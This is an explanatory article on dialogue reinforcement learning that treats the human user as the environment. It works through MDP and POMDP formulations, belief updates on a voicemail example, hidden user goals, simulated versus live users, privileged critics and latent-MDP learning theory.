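# The human user as the environment in dialogue reinforcement learning: hidden goals, changing behaviour, and simulated versus live conversations

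## A conversation as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, sees the result and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts it to act more often in the ways that scored well. Engineers use the method for programs that play games, control robots and write code. They also use it for dialogue assistants, which talk with a person to get something done, such as booking a flight or rewriting a letter. In a conversation, the result of the program's action is a person's reply, and nobody can write down the rule that determines how people reply.

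### The vocabulary, in one exchange

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop, "I need to change something in my last order." The assistant could ask what should change, look up the order first, or guess that the address is wrong and offer to correct it. It asks, and the customer wants to switch the kettle to the larger model, but only if it still arrives by Friday. The assistant checks the stock and reports that the larger kettle would arrive on Monday, so the customer leaves the order unchanged.

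In reinforcement learning, the assistant is the *agent*. The *environment* is everything the assistant interacts with but does not control, which here means the customer and the shop's database. Each message from the assistant is an *action*. The *state* is the situation in which the assistant acts, which in the simplest treatment is the conversation so far. The *policy* is the rule for choosing the next action given the state. For a current assistant, the policy is a language model, which assigns a probability π(a | s) to every possible message *a* in state *s*.

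The *transition function*, P(s′ | s, a), is the probability that the next state is s′ if the assistant takes action *a* in state *s*. In the shop example, it gives the probabilities that the customer, when asked what should change, will mention the kettle, complain about the courier or never reply. The *reward* is a number that scores what happened. A *rollout* is one complete conversation generated with the current policy. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

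A problem in this form is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists its parts for dialogue: states, actions, a transition function, a reward function, a distribution over opening states, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier states or actions. *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of benchmark tasks for training language models over several turns, meets this condition by including all the earlier text in the state.

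The return matters more than the next reward because a good question lowers the immediate reward but raises later ones. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, describes a small ticket-booking system with a reward of +10 for printing the right ticket, −10 for the wrong one and −1 for each question. Suppose the system has narrowed what the traveller wants to two equally likely tickets. Printing one of them immediately gives an average reward of 0. Asking one more question gives −1 and, if the answer identifies the right ticket, printing it gives +10, for a return of 9 before any discounting. A policy that maximised only the immediate reward would print a ticket without asking, since 0 is better than −1.

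A common method today for updating a policy from returns is to compare conversations that start from the same prompt. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) run several such conversations and score each 1 or 0, depending on whether the database ends in the right condition. They then subtract the group's average from each score and divide by the group's spread. If one conversation in four succeeds, its score is 0.75 above the average and the other three are 0.25 below, so the update makes the assistant's words in the successful conversation more likely and its words in the failures less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, the final scores provide no training signal.

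### Inside the message, and after it

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an "action" can have two sizes. At the token level, each token is an action. If the assistant has written "Which item would you" and the policy picks "like", the next state is "Which item would you like", with probability 1. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on making this kind of training stable, therefore defines the token-level transition as deterministic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an introduction to the field, compares it to a page that grows by one token at a time. The choice of token is still random, but that randomness comes from the policy, and the developer can read the probabilities off the model.

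In the formulation of Hong and colleagues, transitions are certain until the special token that ends the message, because the transition function only appends each token to the conversation. After the end token, it also appends the other party's reply, which may be random. In a forty-token message, counting the end token, the first thirty-nine transitions are certain and the last is not.

At the turn level, the whole message is a single action, and the appending of individual tokens is not modelled. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) works at this level, with a transition function that captures how a human user randomly responds to each message. *ArCHer* (2024) shows how to convert a turn-level problem into a token-level one in which any policy that writes token by token has the same value, so neither level is more correct.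 The reasons for preferring turns are practical. *Stratagem* (2026) points out that when the only reward comes at the end, it is hard to tell which of several thousand tokens led to it. *ATPO* (2026), a method for medical dialogue, uses both levels, with tokens nested inside turns.

Much of the reinforcement learning done on language models doesn't include the user's reply. In fine-tuning on human preferences, the model answers one prompt, receives a score and stops. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, classes this as a degenerate MDP with a horizon of one step, and *CPGD* omits the transition function in the single-turn case. When the conversation continues, the user's reaction determines what the assistant sees next, so Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, call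 the user "the environment's transition function".

Nobody has to write that function down to train against it. The update that Zhao and colleagues use adjusts the probabilities of the tokens the assistant wrote and skips the tokens that came from the user or the database, so the trainer doesn't need a theory of how customers reply. The trainer still needs a large number of replies to messages that the current policy is likely to send.

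### Why a person is not a game board

In a board game, the rules define the transition function. A developer can reproduce them exactly, run a thousand games at once, and restart any game from a chosen move. The program can also serve as its own opponent, as the language models in *Stratagem* do.

A code sandbox, a sealed-off computer where an agent can run commands, is nearly as convenient. In the setting of *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), the agent receives a task such as a software issue, acts, reads what the environment returns, and at the end receives a reward of 1 or 0, depending, for instance, on whether its patch passes the relevant tests. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) even treats a coding agent's transition function as deterministic. If the agent went wrong at step nine, the developer can restore the sandbox to step eight, try another command, and attribute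 any difference in the result to that command.

None of this is possible with the shop's customer. A customer cannot unread a clumsy question, and the next customer is a different person with a different order. Even the same person might answer differently on another day. Suh and colleagues note that people also rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) complain in *MIMESIS*, a project at Meta, that conversations with human users cost a lot, are difficult to reproduce and do not scale.

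The notation does not distinguish a human user from a software environment. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) writes the environment's response as a draw from P(· | h, a), where *h* is the history and *a* the latest action. The actions are tool calls, terminal operations or code execution, but the formula would be the same if the agent were talking to a customer instead of using a terminal.

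How well an assistant performs can depend heavily on who plays the user. Phan and colleagues tested one agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with different users on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people, and between 82.4% and 84.4% when one of three leading commercial language models played the customer. Only the user changed, so the gap of about twenty points comes from the environment.

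Part of the shop is easy to copy. Between two messages from the customer, an assistant may look up an order, compare options and change a record, and a developer can duplicate and reset the database behind those steps as easily as a sandbox. Most environments for dialogue training likewise combine software that is easy to copy with a human who is not.

### What the transcript leaves out

A second difficulty, which would remain even if people were perfectly consistent, is that a user's reply depends partly on what they want, which the transcript may not show. For example, two customers might open with the same sentence about changing an order, when one wants a larger kettle and the other has moved house and needs a new delivery address. If the assistant offers to swap the item, the first will say yes and the second will be puzzled, although the two transcripts were identical up to that point.

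In a plain MDP, the agent sees the full state. In a conversation, the assistant sees only part of it and has to act on what it can infer about the rest, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Suh and colleagues build this into their training by giving every conversation an intent, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely, that is visible to the simulated user but hidden from the assistant.

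Some researchers, including Hong and colleagues, still use the plain MDP, with the transcript as the state. This is legitimate because, given a stable population of customers, a transcript fixes a probability for each possible reply, averaged over everyone who might have written those words. But averaging obscures the differences between customers that can make a question worth asking. The shop succeeds or fails with one particular customer, and "What would you like to change?" is useful because the kettle buyer and the person who has moved will answer it differently.

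### From call centres to language models

*POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) credits Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini with the idea, in the late 1990s, of treating dialogue as an MDP and improving the policy by reinforcement learning. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000) set the idea out more fully. It describes any dialogue system by its states, actions and strategy, and adds assumptions about transition probabilities and costs to obtain an MDP. In the same year, *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System* (Singh, Kearns and colleagues) reported on a system at AT&T Labs that learned from dialogues with human users. Speech recognition was the weak point, because an MDP system kept only one guess about what the caller wanted. Even in 2010, Williams put the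 recognition error rate at 20–30% for anything but trivial tasks. According to Young and colleagues, the approach lost momentum as it became clear that the lack of any explicit model of uncertainty was limiting performance.

Also in 2000, Roy, Pineau and Thrun's *Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning* departed from the usual definition of state by making it what the user wanted. The recognised words were only evidence about the state, because "what the user really wants is at best partially observable". The system ran on Flo, a prototype nursing-home robot that could tell the time, go through a medication schedule, give television listings and drive to the kitchen or the bedroom. Over 100 simulated dialogues, the POMDP version earned an average reward of about 231 per dialogue, against 50 for a conventional MDP. Roy and his colleagues also ran a trial with three people,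 which they called preliminary. An exact solution took 729 seconds even for a cut-down problem with seven states, so they used an approximation for the full thirteen. Jason Williams, Steve Young and others spent much of the following decade getting the method to work at realistic sizes, and by 2010 research laboratories were running such systems for the public.

When a user types to a language model, misheard words are mostly no longer a problem, but the user's unstated goal remains one. One task in *LMRL Gym* is a car sale in which the policy writes the seller's lines and the environment supplies the buyer's. By 2026, training frameworks commonly use a second language model to play the user during rollouts.

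That arrangement answers a question as old as the field: should the training conversations be recorded, simulated or live? In *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning of dialogue management*, Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) observed that one could in theory train on human users or on stored dialogues, but that the space of possible dialogues was vast. Stored conversations contain real people, but they were replying to an earlier assistant, not to the message the new policy would have sent. A simulated user will answer any message as often as the developer likes, though each answer is a program's guess at what a person would say. Live users give real replies to the new policy's own messages, but they are slow and cost money, and some of them have to use an assistant that is only half trained.

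## Stating what the assistant cannot see about the user

The shop's assistant cannot observe whether its customer wants a larger kettle or a new delivery address. A POMDP represents this uncertainty as a set of probabilities, with a rule for revising them after each reply. Young and colleagues define a POMDP by eight items, (S, A, T, R, O, Z, γ, b₀). The states S, actions A, transition function T, rewards R and discount factor γ are those of an ordinary MDP. O is the set of observations the assistant can receive. Z gives P(o′ | s′, a), the probability of observation o′ if the assistant took action a and the hidden state is now s′. The initial belief state, b₀, gives the probability of each hidden state before the conversation starts. If 60% of customers who ask to change an order want a different item and 40% have moved house, b₀ is (0.6, 0.4).

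The assistant chooses its action from its belief *b*, but the reward r(s, a) depends on the true state *s*. The state then changes to s′, an observation o′ arrives, and the assistant revises its belief:

b′(s′) = η · P(o′ | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum on the right applies the transition function to the old belief, giving the probability of s′ before the new evidence. Multiplying by P(o′ | s′, a) gives more weight to the states in which o′ was likely. The factor η makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Apart from the step forward in time, the update is Bayes' rule.

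### A voicemail system with two hidden states

Williams and Young (2007), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Spoken Dialog Systems*, illustrate the update with a system small enough to check by hand. A caller has listened to a voicemail message and wants either to save or delete it. The system can save the message, delete it, or ask the caller which to do. When it asks, an error-prone speech recogniser returns "save" or "delete". If the caller wants to save, the recogniser returns "save" with probability 0.8 and "delete" with 0.2. If the caller wants to delete, it returns "save" with probability 0.3 and "delete" with 0.7. The prior is 0.65 for save and 0.35 for delete, and the caller's goal stays the same while the system asks.

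Suppose the system asks and the recogniser returns "delete". The save hypothesis gets a weight of 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13, and the delete hypothesis gets 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245. Dividing the save weight by their sum, 0.375, gives a belief in save of 0.347. The system asks again, and the recogniser returns "save". The weights are now 0.347 × 0.8 for save and 0.653 × 0.3 for delete, so the belief in save rises to 0.586. A second "save" raises it to 0.79, so the two later answers outweigh the single "delete".

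The rewards determine what the system should do with these numbers. Each question has a reward of −1. Doing what the caller wants has a reward of +5, saving a message the caller wanted to delete has a reward of −10, and deleting one the caller wanted to keep has a reward of −20. If the system assigns probability *p* to the caller wanting to save the message, the expected reward is 5*p* − 10(1 − *p*) for saving it now and −20*p* + 5(1 − *p*) for deleting it now.

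| Recogniser output so far | Belief in save | Expected reward if it saves now | Expected reward if it deletes now |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.65 | −0.25 | −11.25 |
| delete | 0.347 | −4.80 | −3.67 |
| delete, save | 0.586 | −1.21 | −9.65 |
| delete, save, save | 0.79 | +1.86 | −14.76 |

Saving breaks even when the system is two-thirds sure that the caller wants to keep the message. Deleting breaks even only when the system is 80% sure that the caller wants the message deleted, because deleting a message the caller wanted to keep carries a penalty of 20.

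The best policy requires more certainty than the break-even points, because another question may prevent a serious mistake. For a single message, with no discounting, it saves when the belief in save is above about 0.75, deletes when that belief is below about 0.14, and asks otherwise. In the run above, it would ask three times and then save, with about a one in five chance that the caller wanted the message deleted.

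The system's first choice shows why it has to plan ahead. At 0.65, saving immediately has an expected reward of −0.25, compared with −1 for asking a question. Asking exactly once and then deciding is also worse than saving immediately, at about −0.83. Asking is better only if the system can ask again after an unhelpful answer, which raises the expected return to about +0.55.

A system that kept only its single best guess could not follow this policy, since it would treat a belief of 0.51 and a belief of 0.99 alike. Williams compared such a system, an MDP, with a POMDP on the small ticket-booking task, with simulated recognition errors. The MDP replaced its guess whenever a new recognition result came in. Both systems earned less reward as the error rate rose, but the POMDP's lead grew.

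### Goal, words and history

A telephone system that sells tickets needs more than two hidden states. Williams and Young (2007) split the state into the user's goal *g*, the user's latest act *u*, and the dialogue history *h*. The act is what the user really said, as opposed to what the recogniser returned. With some assumptions about which part depends on which, the update in the version of Young and colleagues becomes:

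b′(g′, u′, h′) = η · P(o′ | u′) · P(u′ | g′, a) · Σ_g P(g′ | g, a) · Σₕ P(h′ | g′, u′, h, a) · b(g, h)

The observation model, P(o′ | u′), covers errors in recognising and parsing speech. Williams reports that commercial systems at AT&T were 92.1% accurate on yes-or-no questions and 77.6% accurate on the name of a city and state. A recogniser can also return several ranked guesses, and the update uses all of them. If a caller keeps saying "Boston", the system's belief in Boston will therefore grow even if the recogniser ranks it second every time.

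P(u′ | g′, a) is the user model, the probability that someone with goal g′ would say u′ after the system's action *a*. It lets the system treat a reply as evidence about the goal. A kettle buyer is more likely to accept a swap than someone who has moved house, so a "yes" raises the probability that the user is the kettle buyer. If both were equally likely to say yes, the answer would not change the belief. Williams also lets this term depend on the history, since people answer differently when they hear a question for the third time.

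The goal-change model, P(g′ | g, a), gives the probability that the user's goal is now g′, given the previous goal g and the assistant's action a. For example, the kettle buyer no longer wants the exchange after learning that the larger model arrives on Monday. Many early systems assumed that goals never change, and the voicemail system makes the same assumption while it is asking questions.

P(h′ | g′, u′, h, a) is the history model, the system's memory of the dialogue so far. In the ticket system, it tracks whether the traveller's origin and destination are unasked, filled in or confirmed. Without this record, the system couldn't distinguish a first mention of Boston from a confirmed one.

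In the voicemail system, the probabilities 0.8 and 0.3 combine the user model with the observation model. They give the chance of a recogniser output for each goal, without separating the caller's mistakes from the recogniser's. That works with two goals, but larger systems have many more states. The ticket system covers only three cities, yet its 6 goals, 9 histories, 18 user acts and yes/no marker for the first turn multiply to 1,944 states. Young and colleagues estimate that even a moderately sized real system has more than 10¹⁰ each of states, actions and observations, far too many to list.

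Much of that decade's research therefore went into approximate beliefs. One family of methods kept probabilities only for the most likely interpretations and grouped goals that the conversation had not yet distinguished. Another split each goal into parts, such as venue type, food and area, and tracked each part with few links to the others.

### When the user types

A typed transcript supplies both *u* and *h*, which leaves mainly the goal *g* to infer. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) writes the state as a pair, the visible conversation history *h* and the user's latent goal *g*. The user's next message *x* is a draw from P(x | h, y, g), where *y* is the assistant's message. If the goal stays fixed, the belief update reduces to one line:

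b′(g) = η · P(x | h, y, g) · b(g)

All the evidence now comes through the user model, which is broad because people can phrase the same goal in many ways and use the same phrase for different goals. If the voicemail caller typed "get this out of my inbox", the system would receive the text without errors but still couldn't determine whether to archive or delete the message.

Researchers define the hidden goal differently for each task. In *Context-Aware Language Modeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Snell, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the assistant can see the table of available flights but not which flight the customer wants. *IntentRL* (2026) trains an assistant to question users before a long research job, and the hidden goal is the user's complete intent behind a vague first request. In the programming task in *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the hidden goal is a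 finished Python function that the assistant has to reproduce by talking to a simulated collaborator who can see it. These three papers keep the hidden goal fixed for the whole conversation, whereas *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) lets the intent change from turn to turn.

A finished function is a convenient hidden state because a program can test the result against it, but it is an idealisation. Zhou and colleagues concede that a real collaborator might have only a general idea of the product they want. Someone who asks for help with a personal statement may not know what it should say until they have read a draft and disliked it. A POMDP requires a definite *g* on every turn, so for this user *g* would have to be something looser than a finished text, such as the standards by which they will accept or reject one.

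Language-model assistants rarely calculate an explicit belief about the user's goal. The policy receives the transcript and produces a message, and any inference about the goal happens inside the model. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) define the user's true intent as the hidden state, but state that their policy works from the history and keeps no explicit belief about that intent.

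The transcript contains everything the assistant has learned about the user, but evidence is mixed on how well models use it. *BED-LLM* (2025) tested the simplest method, putting the earlier questions and answers in the prompt and asking the model what it now believes. These beliefs often contradicted answers the user had already given. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models evidence over several turns in four controlled environments and probed their beliefs along the way. The models often identified the hidden structure, with larger models generally doing better, but did not reliably turn what they had inferred into well-calibrated predictions.

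An assistant may keep acting on a request that the user has since corrected. If a diner asks for a table on Tuesday and then changes it to Thursday, both days remain in the transcript. A belief update would move the probability from Tuesday to Thursday. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined eight language models on two collections of task-oriented dialogues and found that a constraint the user has replaced can remain accessible inside the model and still influence its action. A component that selectively corrected the model's actions raised task success without rebuilding the complete belief state on every turn.

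Some researchers have gone back to explicit beliefs. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes PUMA, a system that maintains a belief about the user's hidden state on every turn, predicts how each possible action would change that state, and weighs what an action would reveal against what it would achieve. The paper reports better outcomes in long dialogues. However, the designer has to decide in advance what a user's state consists of, which is unnecessary for a policy that works from the transcript.

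### Is the transcript already the state?

One can object that the hidden state is unnecessary, since Hong and colleagues can train on a plain MDP whose state is the transcript. Snell and colleagues use both descriptions in one paper, first introducing dialogue as an MDP whose state is the conversation history and later defining a POMDP whose hidden part is the customer's flight.

The objection is formally correct. Write b(g | h) for the belief that follows from transcript *h*. The probability of the user's next message is then an average over goals:

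P(x | h, y) = Σ_g b(g | h) · P(x | h, y, g)

The left-hand side depends only on the transcript and the assistant's latest message, not on the goal, as the Markov condition requires. One can average the reward over goals in the same way. The best policy that uses transcripts therefore has the same expected return as the best policy that uses beliefs.

In the voicemail system, after "delete" and then "save", the probability that the next output is "save" is 0.586 × 0.8 + 0.414 × 0.3, or about 0.593. Someone with enough recordings could find that number by counting how often "save" comes next, without considering what callers want.

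The equivalence assumes a fixed population of users. Suppose the voicemail system moved to an office where only 35% of callers want to save. Each caller would answer as before and the recogniser would make the same errors, but the sequence "delete, save, save" would leave the belief in save at only 0.52. The best policy would then be to ask again instead of saving. The move changes only the prior in the POMDP, but in the transcript MDP it changes transition probabilities and expected rewards throughout the conversation, and the MDP description does not show that these changes have a single cause.

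The equivalence also concerns the best possible policy, and a trained language model may fall short of it. A model can have the evidence in its prompt and still weigh it badly, as the diner's change of day illustrates. It is also hard to understand when to ask a question and what to show the judge without referring to the hidden goal.

### What makes a question worth asking

A transcript MDP can assign a high value to asking a question. If conversations that include a question tend to end better in training, the policy will learn to ask more. The user's hidden goal explains why asking helps and which questions help. A question is useful when different goals make different answers likely and also call for different actions. If the shop stocks the larger kettle only in black, customers asked for their favourite colour will give varied answers, but those answers won't change what the assistant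 should do.

The programming task of Zhou and colleagues illustrates how much missing information can matter. The assistant receives a short description of a function that omits many details, and it succeeds if its code passes ten hidden tests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, succeeded on 6.9% of the tasks when it had to write the code immediately and on 22.4% when it could first exchange messages with a simulated collaborator. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 16.2% to 40.4%. The collaborator could see the correct code when it answered, which most human clients could not, so these gains probably overstate the benefit of conversation.

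A model trained on examples of clarifying questions may still not learn to ask them. Li and colleagues used questions such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", which is ambiguous when the accompanying table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on sample conversations that included clarifying questions, but on the main test set it asked for clarification in none of the ambiguous cases. Another model, which was only instructed to choose between asking and answering, asked more often when the request was clear (41.0%) than when it was ambiguous (32.9%).

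Their remedy is to reward each clarifying question for the information it gets from the user. A frozen copy of the model calculates the log-probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the transcript and once with it removed, and the difference is the reward. If the reply raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the user says only "yes, please", the reward is close to zero. The calculation requires the correct answer, which is available to the trainer but not to the policy.

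A reward for good questions has no effect on a model that never asks any, so Li and colleagues added a bonus for asking when a label marks the request as ambiguous. They also added a penalty for not asking in those cases or for asking when the request is clear. The trained model asked in 87.3% of the ambiguous cases and 26.0% of the clear ones. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose from 0.581 after fine-tuning to 0.795. Without the bonus, the model asked in far fewer of the ambiguous cases.

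The result shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model when to ask, but the training relied heavily on labels marking which requests were ambiguous and on a simulated user that had access to the true intent. Only about 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so even the trained model asked more questions about clear requests than about ambiguous ones.

### Showing the judge what the policy cannot see

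In the training set-up of Suh and colleagues, two language models act as judges. Each receives the conversation and the intent hidden from the assistant, and scores how well the assistant met the user's needs from 0 to 10.

A judge can fairly score the assistant using a goal that the assistant cannot see, as the voicemail system shows. A judge who knows the caller's goal gives +5 for saving at the start if the caller wanted to save and −10 if not. The policy can't tell those callers apart, so training averages over them. Since 65% of callers want to save, the average is 0.65 × 5 − 0.35 × 10 = −0.25, the value in the table above. The policy learns the correct value of guessing as long as each goal is as common in training as it is among real users.

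A judge who saw only the transcript would have to estimate the same average directly, with the same uncertainty as the assistant. Suppose the shop's assistant wrongly assumes a change of address, updates the record and receives a polite "thanks" from a customer who has given up. A judge who knows about the kettle can mark this as a failure, even though the transcript looks like a success.

The intent itself can be wrong. Suh and colleagues obtained theirs by having a language model summarise what each user wanted from recorded conversations. These summaries can include only what the user revealed to the earlier assistant, so neither the judge nor the policy has access to a wish the user never expressed.

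Hidden information can also go to a *critic*, a model used only in training that estimates how well a conversation is going. Zhou and colleagues gave their critic the reference code, while the policy received only the conversation. The critic rated sixteen candidate messages for each turn, and training steered the policy towards the better-rated half. The trained assistant solved 40.4% of the programming tasks. When the critic was also given only the conversation, the assistant solved 31.2%, less than the 34.4% achieved by a simpler method without a critic.

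In the more usual arrangement, the critic predicts the return and the trainer subtracts the prediction from the actual result. Suppose that kettle exchanges succeed 90% of the time and address changes 50%. A critic that is given the goal can predict 0.9 or 0.5, so a successful address change receives more credit than a successful kettle exchange. Without the goal, the critic has to predict something in between, and the policy receives credit or blame for the type of customer it happened to meet. The group comparison described earlier partly corrects for differences in difficulty between goals without a critic, provided that every conversation in the group has the same hidden goal.

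Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, explain that subtracting a prediction based on extra information leaves the average update unchanged if, given the conversation so far, that information is independent of the token the policy is about to write. A goal that the user had from the start meets this condition, because the policy chose its token without seeing the goal. The user's next reply and a goal that the assistant's message has just changed don't meet it, because both may depend on that token. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove a related result in which the critic needs only some signal that depends on the hidden state, not the whole state. In dialogue, a rough note of the user's intent could therefore be enough.

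The experiments so far come mostly from puzzles and mathematics. Venkatraman and colleagues found the largest benefit on Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn and the critic could see the solved grid. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gave a critic the reference answers to mathematics problems. Training rewards rose faster, but the score on a separate competition test peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting to a small set of problems. Updates that are correct on average for the training problems do not prevent this overfitting.

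It is riskier to let a model that has been given the hidden goal write the messages for the policy to copy. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that this changes what the policy is trained towards, and that the informed model may favour reasoning that the policy cannot reproduce from its own input. In the shop, a model already told about the kettle would check the stock without asking what the customer wanted to change, and an assistant trained to imitate it would learn to guess the customer's request instead of asking.

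## Differences between users and changes within one user

Four kinds of difference can make users' replies vary, and they call for different models. Users can differ from the start, as the shop's kettle buyer and the customer who has moved house do. A user can change their mind during the conversation, as the kettle buyer does on hearing the delivery date. The same person's preferences can also change over the following months; the kettle buyer may have a child and come to care more about price than design. Finally, the mix of people who write in can change, as it may after the shop redesigns its website.

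| What varies | What stays fixed | How to model it | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users differ from one another | Each user's goal and habits during the conversation | A hidden type, drawn once per conversation | Replies are consistent within a conversation and differ between conversations |
| A goal or mood shifts during the conversation | The chance of each shift | A hidden type that can switch between turns | A run of replies fits one goal, then a run fits another |
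| One person's preferences change over weeks | How often events change preferences, and by how much | A hidden state carried from one conversation to the next | It shows only if conversations with the same person are linked and dated |
| The user population changes | Possibly nothing | New estimates from recent conversations | A user model fitted to last year's conversations predicts this year's worse |

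### A changing user in an unchanging environment

An environment is non-stationary if its transition or reward rule changes over time. A caller can change their mind in a stationary environment, even though the same question then gets a different answer. Suppose that callers' goals flip with a fixed probability of 10% per turn, and that the probabilities of each answer given the goal are also fixed. If the goal is part of the hidden state, a flip is an ordinary state transition, and the problem is a stationary POMDP. The environment is non-stationary only if the rules themselves change, for example if callers start to change their minds on 30% of turns.

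The distinction determines which data a trainer can use. If the law governing users' behaviour is fixed, a two-year-old conversation is still good evidence, including of how people change their minds. Once that law changes, the conversation describes an environment that no longer exists, and collecting more like it makes the trainer more confident in wrong estimates.

Researchers don't use the word "non-stationary" consistently. *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (2020) studies bandits, which are simple reinforcement-learning problems where an action affects only the immediate reward. It applies the word to an example in which a user switches between modes of behaviour with fixed probabilities. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) points out that this usage conflicts with probability theory, where a process can change constantly and still be stationary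 if its statistical properties stay the same over time.

Whether a problem counts as non-stationary can even depend on how it is described. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) show this in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* with a choice between two options. Option 1 always gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. Before each round, a hidden coin toss sets the probability for option 2 to either 0 or 1. The reward distribution keeps changing if the description includes the hidden setting, but stays fixed if option 2 is described only as giving a reward half the time. The agent's experience is the same either way. An oracle that saw the setting would average 0.9 per round, but no real agent can expect more than 0.8. Similarly, a user's mood is worth tracking only if it lasts, because a mood that is redrawn on every turn and leaves no trace is just noise in the replies.

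Any non-stationary environment can formally be treated as stationary by including in the hidden state which law is in force, but somebody then has to supply the probability of moving from one law to another. A company can count how often callers change their minds, because it happens every day, but if it redesigns its website only once, it has no other redesigns from which to estimate the effect. Choi, Yeung and Zhang state in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* that learning is impossible if the changes have no regularity at all.

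### Users who differ but stay the same

Suppose 60% of users want a short answer and 40% a long one, and the assistant earns 1 for the right length and 0 for the wrong one. An assistant that treats everybody as the average user does best by always answering briefly, which earns 0.6 on average. If it first asks which length the user wants, and asking reduces the reward by 0.1, it can give each user the right length and earn 0.9.

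Guessing would be better than asking if more than 90% of users wanted short answers. It would also be better in the 60/40 case if users' stated preferences matched their actual preferences less than 70% of the time.

Careless pooling can hide the value of asking altogether. If a simulated user draws every reaction afresh from the 60/40 split, it might ask for a long answer and still be 60% likely to prefer a short one on the next turn. The user's answer doesn't help predict the next reaction, so asking earns at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and an assistant trained with this simulator learns not to ask. Although the proportions are right on every turn, the simulator should draw the user's type once and keep it for the whole conversation.

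*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) introduced the *hidden-parameter MDP* for control tasks such as swinging bats of different lengths. At the start of each task, the environment draws a parameter θ from a prior distribution, and the transition function becomes T(s′ | s, a, θ). The agent knows when a new task begins, and if it also knew θ, it would face an ordinary MDP. Because θ stays fixed until the next task, the belief update takes the same one-line form as for a fixed goal.

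Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, applied the model to dialogue. Their parameter, *z*, stands for whatever makes one person respond differently from another, such as a traveller's budget and interests. In the original version all tasks shared one reward function, but here *z* also affects the reward, because two travellers may value the same itinerary differently. To generate training conversations, they had a language model describe different kinds of people and then write a dialogue for each. The imagined people often revealed their traits before anyone asked, which would have given the assistant little reason to learn to ask, so a further step rewrote the dialogues to make the traits emerge gradually.

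If the number of types, *M*, is finite, the model is called a *latent MDP*. Each type has its own transition and reward functions. The environment selects a type at the start of each conversation, but the learner does not observe which. Theorists have asked how many conversations a learner needs if it starts without knowing the types or how they behave.

Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) proved in *RL for Latent MDPs* that learning can take a very large number of episodes in the worst case. Some latent MDPs require at least on the order of (SA/M)^M / ε² episodes, where *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *M* the number of types and ε the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. Their hard case resembles a combination lock. One exact sequence of *M* actions earns a reward from one type, and every other sequence earns no reward and gives no clue to the correct one.

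Learning becomes feasible, with the number of episodes growing only polynomially, if the learner finds out the user's type after each conversation. A shop can sometimes learn the type from the final order, which shows what the customer wanted. Learning is also feasible if the types behave differently enough and the learner starts with a reasonably good model of each. In simulations with seven types, 15 states and three actions, the learner found the best policy when it was told the user's type after each conversation. When it had to infer the types from a poor starting model, it settled on a wrong description of them and a worse policy.

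Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, worked out how long each conversation must be for efficient learning. They assume that any two types of user differ by at least δ in how they respond to every action in every state, measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two types give to any set of responses. Each conversation must then last about log(L/ε)/δ² turns, up to a constant, where *L* is the number of types. By that point the history identifies the type with an error probability of at most ε. The voicemail callers differ by 0.5 when the system asks its question, because the recogniser returns "save" with probability 0.8 for one goal and 0.3 for the other. If the difference were 0.1, the system would need about 25 times as many turns. Adding types has a much smaller effect,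 because the required length grows only with the logarithm of their number.

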